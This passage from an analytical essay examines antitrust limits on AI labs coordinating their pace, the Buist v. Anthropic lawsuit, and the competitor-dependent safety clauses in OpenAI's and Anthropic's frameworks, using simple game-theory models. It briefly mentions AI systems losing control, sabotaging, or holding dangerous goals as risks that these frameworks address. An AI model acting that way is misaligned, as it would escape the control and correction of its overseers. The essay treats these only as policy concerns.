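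The most relevant precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' society had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act doesn't let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. Askell and colleagues' central argument, that competition can make AI companies careless, looks uncomfortably similar to the engineers' failed defence.

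A lab would do better to argue that cooperation improves competition. For example, a shared safety test could let buyers compare products whose risks they can't judge themselves, and fewer accidents might lead more people to buy AI products. These arguments support shared testing more easily than agreed delays. Holland & Knight similarly distinguish labs that promise one another to slow down from labs that fund safety research together but set their own timetables.

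In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection. If they notify the government, they are liable only for actual damages, not the usual triple damages. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection partial, and a promise to do less research is hard to present as a research venture.

### Which forms of cooperation carry the most legal risk

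Courts have not ruled on most of these forms of cooperation between AI labs, so any ranking is a judgment. The order below runs from least to most legal risk, based on how directly each form affects what labs sell and when.

| Form | Example | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | A lab warns rivals about a way round their safeguards | Low, if the warning leaves out prices, plans and release dates |
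| Common tests | Labs measure dangerous abilities in the same way, and each decides what to do about the results | Fairly low |
| Joint standards | Labs define adequate protection against theft of a model | Moderate, and higher if small rivals cannot afford to comply |
| Agreed release conditions | No lab releases a model with a certain ability until it passes a safeguard test | High, because the condition can delay products |
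| Agreed slower pace | Labs limit the computing power they use for training | Highest, because the purpose is to slow development |

Sharing threat information has the clearest official support. In a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which both enforce American antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A legal commentary on Mondaq explains that the statement covers technical details, such as an attack's signature, rather than costs, output or strategy. A lab could therefore warn its rivals that a certain prompt defeats a safeguard, but it would take more risk if it added that the fix will delay its next model until May.

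One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says that many industry groups have set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. For example, requiring labs to employ 200 security staff might help prevent model theft, but it would also keep a start-up with 50 employees from competing with the leading labs.

A common test can be hard to distinguish from an agreement not to release a model until it passes. If three labs publish the same test and each decides independently to wait for a pass, they may behave exactly as if they had promised one another to wait. But only a promise gives each lab a reason to expect the others to wait next time, and that promise also creates the legal risk. In general, the forms of cooperation that would do most to end a race are the most likely to break the law.

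Outside evaluators may reduce this conflict. Holland & Knight note that a lab can let them in without coordinating with competitors. An evaluator could also tell other labs that one lab meets a published safety standard without revealing that lab's product plans. But using an evaluator to pass on release dates or police an agreed slowdown would not make the underlying agreement lawful.

### The request for a waiver

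In December 2024, before the pacing debate began, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies later opened an inquiry into replacing them. The withdrawal left American companies with less guidance on how the agencies would judge a collaboration, though it didn't make any collaboration illegal. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that "clarity on antitrust regulation" would help determine how labs could work together on safety standards.

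On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that labs coordinate their pace and asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied two days later that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety and not a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. If so, Altman and Amodei may both have been right, because they were talking about different kinds of cooperation.

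Officials were unsympathetic to the request for an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to "moat digging", as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought labs could work on safety under existing law and offered any leading lab a meeting. Two former officials who had been tough on large technology companies, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption. Kanter said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

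These statements don't settle whether labs may agree to slow down. The commentary on Mondaq treats talks about release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation as legally riskier than warnings about threats. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and a company can already ask it for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. Either would reassure labs about the department's intentions but wouldn't bind a court or stop customers from suing, although a judge might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

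Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data from them. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed source, reported that senators had added the proposal to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes this more cautiously as an attempt. Neither report establishes that the exemption became law. On the reported terms, it would mostly protect cooperation that already carries the least legal risk, and would not cover an agreement on the pace of AI development.

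### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI) in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies broke the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs hope to represent paying subscribers across the country, who they say will get less for their money.

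*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based on public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, labs will have a reason not to ask publicly whether a plan is legal, which would be bad even for people who oppose the plan.

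The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety worries are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between technology companies control its safety. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own (Hindustan Times, *'Violates antitrust laws'*), and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

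Proving an agreement may be harder. Altman and Musk never endorsed the whole of Amodei's plan, and labs went on releasing models that autumn. The companies can argue that they expressed similar opinions and then each did what it wanted. The vagueness of their statements gave rivals little assurance, but it helps the companies in court. A detailed pact with dates and inspections would have been much better evidence of restraint, but the plaintiffs could also have used it to prove an agreement.

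The subscribers must also show that the alleged agreement harmed them, which requires estimating how good the models would have become without it. Even small individual losses could lead to large damages. For example, using invented numbers, if 30 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for six months, the damages would be $180 million, or $540 million once tripled. That is about 5% of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter.

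By mid-November the parties were still arguing over procedure. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate its part of the case and take it to private arbitration. The judge refused to allow the separation, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The refusal doesn't decide whether the four companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would have been illegal.

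### Whether an exemption would do more good than harm

The case for an exemption is strongest if fear of antitrust law stops labs from doing useful safety work. There is little sign that it has stopped the less risky forms of cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, and the talks Lehane described all went ahead without a waiver. But labs may have dropped other projects on legal advice, and outsiders would not normally hear about them. A list of such projects, with the lawyers' reasons, would be the best evidence for changing the law.

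Opponents think an exemption would mainly benefit the companies that asked for it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Some smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption could strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. If leading labs were allowed to discuss safety standards in private, they could easily choose ones that suit their own products. An exemption could reduce this danger by covering only listed topics, requiring the labs to keep records for the FTC, and expiring after a few years.

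In November, most of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would help. The Chamber chose the experts and offered "exemption or guidance" as a single option, so its survey is only a rough measure of professional opinion. One respondent objected even to weighing safety against lost competition, partly because of the engineers' case, and warned that agencies might then have to weigh many other social goals. Another thought regulation before release was the best policy.

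Guidance seems enough for threat warnings and common tests. It is a weak basis for an agreed slowdown, since private plaintiffs could still sue and a later administration could withdraw it. Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the pace itself, for instance through the compulsory waiting period that Amodei later proposed. A lab that obeys such a law isn't making a deal with its rivals, though Ferguson's worry about moats would still apply to its terms.

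## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

A lab can make its restraint depend on its rivals' behaviour without making an agreement with them. Its published policy can include competitor-dependent clauses, which set out what the lab will do if competitors are more careful than it is, less careful, or far behind. Most of these clauses are in frontier safety frameworks, the policies that tie a lab's safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its most advanced models.

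### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter made an early safety commitment that depended on a competitor's progress. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Askell and colleagues mentioned this promise in their 2019 paper as a response to the danger of racing. If OpenAI kept this promise, a careful leader would have one fewer rival and more time for safety work.

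OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and kept the right to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close it was to building AGI. The founders of the leading labs have rarely seen one another as sharing their values. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise among the features meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the promise from the principles it published in April 2026, although the charter was still online in June.

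### How Anthropic's pause became conditional

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised almost unconditionally to pause if its safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". The exception for competitors covered only an extreme emergency. For example, if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

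The October 2024 revision extended the exception to ordinary competitors. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including that from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

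This exception was in a footnote, but the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the policy had always warned that it might change if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The employee concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

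Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) made competitors' behavior central to the policy, where earlier versions had treated it as an exception. It gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other labs did. It now argued that society cares about the total risk from all labs, and that if one lab paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace of development and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

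In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that every leading lab make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep thorough records of its internal AI development, and publish the results. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

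It does commit to delaying its work in two situations. Both depend on the idea of a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 meant roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
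| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost or effort | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anthropic is level with several competitors, and at least one is careless | No specific promise to delay |

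The last row is an inference from what Anthropic's own list leaves out. It describes a close race with a reckless rival, which is among the most dangerous situations in the 2013 model. The promise to match careful competitors is also fragile because it applies only if all of them are careful. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of qualifying, there would be only a 66% chance that the promise applied.

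Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April 2026, it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and called this a clarification. It went slightly further in July, writing in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases the list doesn't cover. This gives rivals some indication of Anthropic's intentions but doesn't oblige it to do anything.

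### What other labs' frameworks allow

OpenAI added a clause that depends on competitors' behaviour to its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). According to the company's summary in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain "more protective", presumably than those of the rival that prompted the change.

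Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its framework. It described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant labs adopted them, and said its own adoption might depend on what the others did. Meta's framework of the same month had no such clause, but its most serious category was for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. It is harder to argue that a Meta model meets that description if a rival's model already makes the same attack possible.

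The table compares the explicit clauses. For version 3.0, it shows the procedure Anthropic must follow if it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk that other labs already create.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | What changes | What floor remains | Must the public be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI stops competing and helps | Not applicable | Not specified |
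| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a catastrophe | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Restrictions may loosen | Not specified | Yes, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Required safeguards may be lowered | Not specified | Yes, it must acknowledge the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other labs don't adopt similar measures | Google DeepMind | It may not adopt some measures itself | Not specified | Not specified |
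| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Safeguard requirements may change | No meaningful rise in overall risk, and safeguards that stay more protective | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic argues that it adds relatively little | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, plus the board and trustees if the argument plays a major role | Anthropic may go ahead | Its own safety plan, which it can revise | Yes, in a public report with redactions |

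Each lab decides for itself whether its rivals have met the condition. Anthropic has the strictest internal procedure. If comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be independent of its investors. The report must explain how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what the company has done to encourage regulation. OpenAI's clause sets the clearest minimum standard because it limits how far the company may go, as well as specifying who must approve.

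### Whether any lab has used a clause

By early December 2026, no lab had publicly said that it had changed its safeguards or its schedule under one of these clauses. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so its silence is fairly good evidence that it hasn't used its 2025 clause. Silence is weaker evidence for labs that made no such promise.

When OpenAI last announced a change to its rules, it was tightening them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. It promised stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards during development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the monitoring adds an overhead of about 20% in computing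 power. That overhead could tempt a lab to use its clause about competitors, because a rival that doesn't monitor its models can use the same computing power for other work.

Amodei didn't present Anthropic's delay to its next model in November 2026 as an example of the promise for a lab in the lead, though it looks like one. He said Anthropic had acted "proactively", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic would also struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, because its American rivals are close behind.

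It is also unclear whether any Anthropic model counts as highly capable. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which sounds close to the threshold. But in July 2026 Anthropic had specified that it wouldn't consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be while the overall rate of progress stayed constant or fell. METR's comparison alone therefore can't settle the question, because progress must also be visibly faster than in the past.

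A lab can also loosen its safeguards by rewriting its policy instead of invoking a clause in it. Anthropic did this in February 2026 to address a situation that it said did not yet exist.

### When a conditional promise helps

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two careful labs get a payoff of 4 each, and two careless labs get 2 each. If only one lab is careless, it gets 5 and the careful lab gets 0.

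Suppose that both labs promise to be careful for as long as the other is, and that each notices a breach a quarter of the way through the race. A careful lab that meets one that cheats gets 0 for the first quarter and 2 for the rest, an average of 1.5. The lab that cheats gets 5 for the first quarter and 2 for the rest, an average of 2.75, which is less than the 4 it could have had by keeping its promise. The game has become a stag hunt, and a lab does better on average by starting out careful if it is more than 29% sure that its rival will too.

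In Askell and colleagues' terms, the promise lowers both a careful lab's exposure and a careless lab's advantage. It works only if labs notice breaches soon enough, which with these payoffs means before the race is two-thirds over. If each lab took three-quarters of the race to notice, a lab that cheated would average 4.25, which is again more than it would get by being careful.

OpenAI's 2025 clause allows it to loosen its safeguards if a rival drops its own. This could deter the rival from doing so, because the rival would expect OpenAI to respond and take away part of its gain. A clause like this can make both labs safer even if it looks irresponsible.

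However, the threat deters only rivals that prefer mutual care to mutual carelessness. Suppose one lab thinks AI is so safe that mutual carelessness is worth 4.5 to it. If it cheats and its rival responds after a quarter of the race, it averages about 4.6, more than the 4 it would get from mutual care. The rival's response then doesn't deter the lab and only makes the rival careless too.

A threat must also be clear. OpenAI says only that it "may" adjust its requirements, so a rival can't tell which safeguards OpenAI would drop or how much faster it would then move. The four conditions don't mention restoring the safeguards if the rival becomes more careful. In the version of the game with quick responses, a careless lab would have a reason to become careful again if its rival would then restore its own safeguards. The lab has less to gain if it doubts that this will happen.

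### How loosening can spread

OpenAI's floor prevents it from becoming the most careless lab, but the most careless lab can still affect everyone else's standards. Suppose three labs each test their models for ten weeks, and the third cuts its testing to two. If the other two only had to stay more protective than the third, they could cut their testing to three weeks. Neither would be the most careless, but the average would fall from ten weeks to less than three.

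OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk should prevent such a drastic fall, but it works less well if many labs apply it one at a time. Suppose a careless lab creates a 10% risk of disaster, and each of four other labs would add 2 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. Each could call its own addition small, but together they would raise the risk to 18%.

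Clauses that let a lab loosen its safeguards when a rival does can also spread carelessness by mistake, because labs see little of one another's safety work. Suppose 10% of rivals are careless. A careless rival looks careless 80% of the time, and a careful one looks careless 20% of the time, perhaps because it keeps its safeguards secret. A rival that looks careless then has only a 31% chance of being careless, so a lab that loosens its safeguards on this evidence will usually be responding to a careful rival.

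The rival then sees that the other lab really has relaxed its safeguards. If the rival has a similar clause, it can relax its own in response, which seems to confirm the original suspicion. Both labs will have followed their policies, and neither will have intended to cheat.

If a second independent test with the same error rates also suggests carelessness, the chance that the rival is careless rises from 31% to 64%, and a third such result raises it to about 88%. OpenAI's promise to confirm the change rigorously is therefore an important part of its clause, although the company doesn't say how sure it must be. Embedded evaluators could provide some of these checks if they were allowed to tell other labs what they found.

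Anthropic and OpenAI put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Suppose each thinks there is a 31% chance that a rival is careless. OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards, because it hasn't confirmed that the rival is careless. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors wouldn't require it to delay, because a 69% chance isn't strong evidence that the rival is careful. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it will use its best judgment.

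This gives careful labs a reason to publish evidence of their safeguards, since doing so could oblige Anthropic to match them. Anthropic says it hopes for such "legible demonstrations". But a careful lab that keeps its methods secret to prevent theft would look much the same to Anthropic as a careless one.

A lab can misjudge how advanced a rival is, as well as how careful it is. Anthropic's duty to delay when it is ahead ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Labs have often preferred to overestimate their competitors, as Musk advised OpenAI to do in 2016. If Anthropic did the same, it could give up a delay even though it had plenty of time for one. A leader could also delay because it wrongly believed nobody was close, since rivals don't always reveal their progress. DeepMind, for example, kept its language model Gopher secret for a year after training it.

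### When restraint by one lab makes little difference

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that one lab's restraint may leave the total risk about the same. This argument is stronger for some kinds of risk than for others.

Suppose two labs each have a model that would create a 10% risk of disaster on its own, and lab A can reduce its own risk to 2% by delaying. If the danger is that a terrorist will use a model to build a biological weapon, the terrorist can use lab B's model instead, so the total risk stays close to 10%. But if the danger is that either lab might lose control of its own system, and the two risks are independent, lab A's delay reduces the total risk from 19% to about 12%. A careless rival is therefore a much better excuse for relaxing safeguards against misuse than for relaxing safeguards against a lab's own accidents.

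Version 3.0 reflects some of this difference. Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its industry recommendation on sabotage by AI systems even without a common standard, but doesn't guarantee it. It is less confident of meeting its recommendation for models that can automate AI research, which calls for protection against theft, insiders and dangerous goals in the model itself. Dangerous goals are largely an accident risk, so a careless rival doesn't make Anthropic's precautions against them pointless.

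Anthropic also argues that a lab that stops loses influence. It loses revenue, staff and access to the best models, so it can do less safety research and set less of an example. Amodei writes in his November essay that the race to the top works better for a leading company, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. If this is right, a long unilateral pause harms safety in these ways. Restraint by a single lab still makes a catastrophe less likely in Gan's model, but the model doesn't include the example a leading lab sets or the value of research that its rivals can copy.

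Anthropic's own delay in November shows that it sees a point in some unilateral restraint. A lab can consistently delay for six weeks while declining to promise that it will stop for as long as its safeguards are inadequate. But the delay weakens the idea that a close race leaves a lab no room for restraint, and Anthropic could have promised a limited delay in its policy instead of none.

### The case against conditional commitments

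Critics object that a safety commitment is most useful when competition makes it hard to keep, which is when version 3.0 stops requiring a delay. A lab with a clear lead has time to delay anyway, and a lab whose rivals are all careful loses little by being careful too. The old commitment mattered because it would also have applied in a close race with a careless competitor.

The timing gives this objection some support, because the policy was becoming harder to satisfy when Anthropic rewrote it. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It still concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it was dealing with the risk of misaligned models, but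 not necessarily to pause.

Some critics feel misled. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. They contrasted it with vaguer promises about not pushing AI capabilities forward and told him to hold Anthropic to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now think no lab's safety promises are worth anything.

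OpenAI's clause drew a similar reaction a year earlier. Fortune (2025) describes it as a focus of criticism of the new framework and quotes a response from Max Tegmark, whose institute grades the labs. In the same framework, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a danger and left it to other measures, such as its usage policies, so critics already had reason to see the revision as a retreat.

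The best argument for making safety promises conditional on what competitors do is that an unconditional promise achieves little if the lab won't keep it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic would have kept its old promise to pause in 30% of the cases where it applied. If the new promises cover 40% of those cases and Anthropic keeps them 90% of the time, it will delay in 36% of the original cases, slightly more than before. Rivals would also know better when to expect a delay. But if the new promises cover only 20% of the original cases, Anthropic will delay in 18% of them.

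Nobody knows these numbers, but Anthropic has made it harder for rivals to believe the 90% figure. It dropped the old commitment before a careless competitor had tested it, so a rival now has to ask whether it would also drop the new ones. The policy lets Anthropic's board change them after consulting the trustees, and Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. A conditional promise supports cooperation only if rivals expect it to still be in force when they meet the condition. Six months' notice of any weakening would help by giving rivals time to respond before the safeguards changed.

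### Whether the clauses descend from the early race models

The clauses closely follow the reasoning of the early literature and may have drawn on it, but their history is only partly documented.

| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The 2013 model influenced the 2019 paper | Askell and colleagues cite its journal version when they introduce the race to the bottom in AI | Documented |
| The charter's promise informed the 2019 paper | Askell and colleagues worked at OpenAI and mention the promise | Documented |
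| One lab's framework influenced another's | Anthropic and OpenAI both credit the same outside proposal | Documented for the frameworks, not for these clauses |
| The 2019 paper influenced Anthropic's clauses | Shared vocabulary, and an author who later joined Anthropic | Plausible |
| Anthropic's 2024 footnote influenced OpenAI's 2025 clause | Similar wording, six months apart | Resemblance only |

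The frameworks have a common source. Amodei credited the idea of a responsible scaling policy to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says its approach draws on the proposal METR introduced. This explains why both labs tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, but not why they made some of those safeguards depend on competitors.

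People from OpenAI could also have brought the 2019 paper's argument to Anthropic. Askell, the paper's lead author, later joined Anthropic, and Amodei worked at OpenAI when the paper appeared. Even if they did bring the argument, the policy's drafters may not have used it.

The shared vocabulary is limited evidence that the 2019 paper influenced Anthropic's wording. Anthropic uses both "collective action problem" and "race to the bottom" in version 3.0 without citing the paper, and both terms are much older than AI policy. Askell and colleagues loosened Elster's definition of a collective action problem, which came from the economist Thomas Schelling. Anyone at Anthropic with a background in economics could have arrived at the same description independently.

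The reasoning matches more closely than the vocabulary. Askell and colleagues define cooperation as developing AI responsibly "with the understanding that others will do likewise", and Anthropic promises almost the same thing if all its competitors are careful. In a footnote, they also consider a company that thinks its own system is worse than having no such system at all, but releases it because a rival's would be even worse. Anthropic's procedure for comparing its risks with those of other labs covers much the same case.

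The 2019 paper described that case as an extreme outcome of a race to the bottom, and its proposals were meant to keep labs from reaching it. Anthropic treats it as a situation that a responsible lab may have to plan for, with a board vote and a public explanation. If the policy is based on the paper, Anthropic kept the paper's account of the problem but became more pessimistic about the solution. Drafts of the policy, or a first-hand account of writing Appendix A, which lists Anthropic's commitments related to competitors, could show whether Anthropic had the earlier work in mind.
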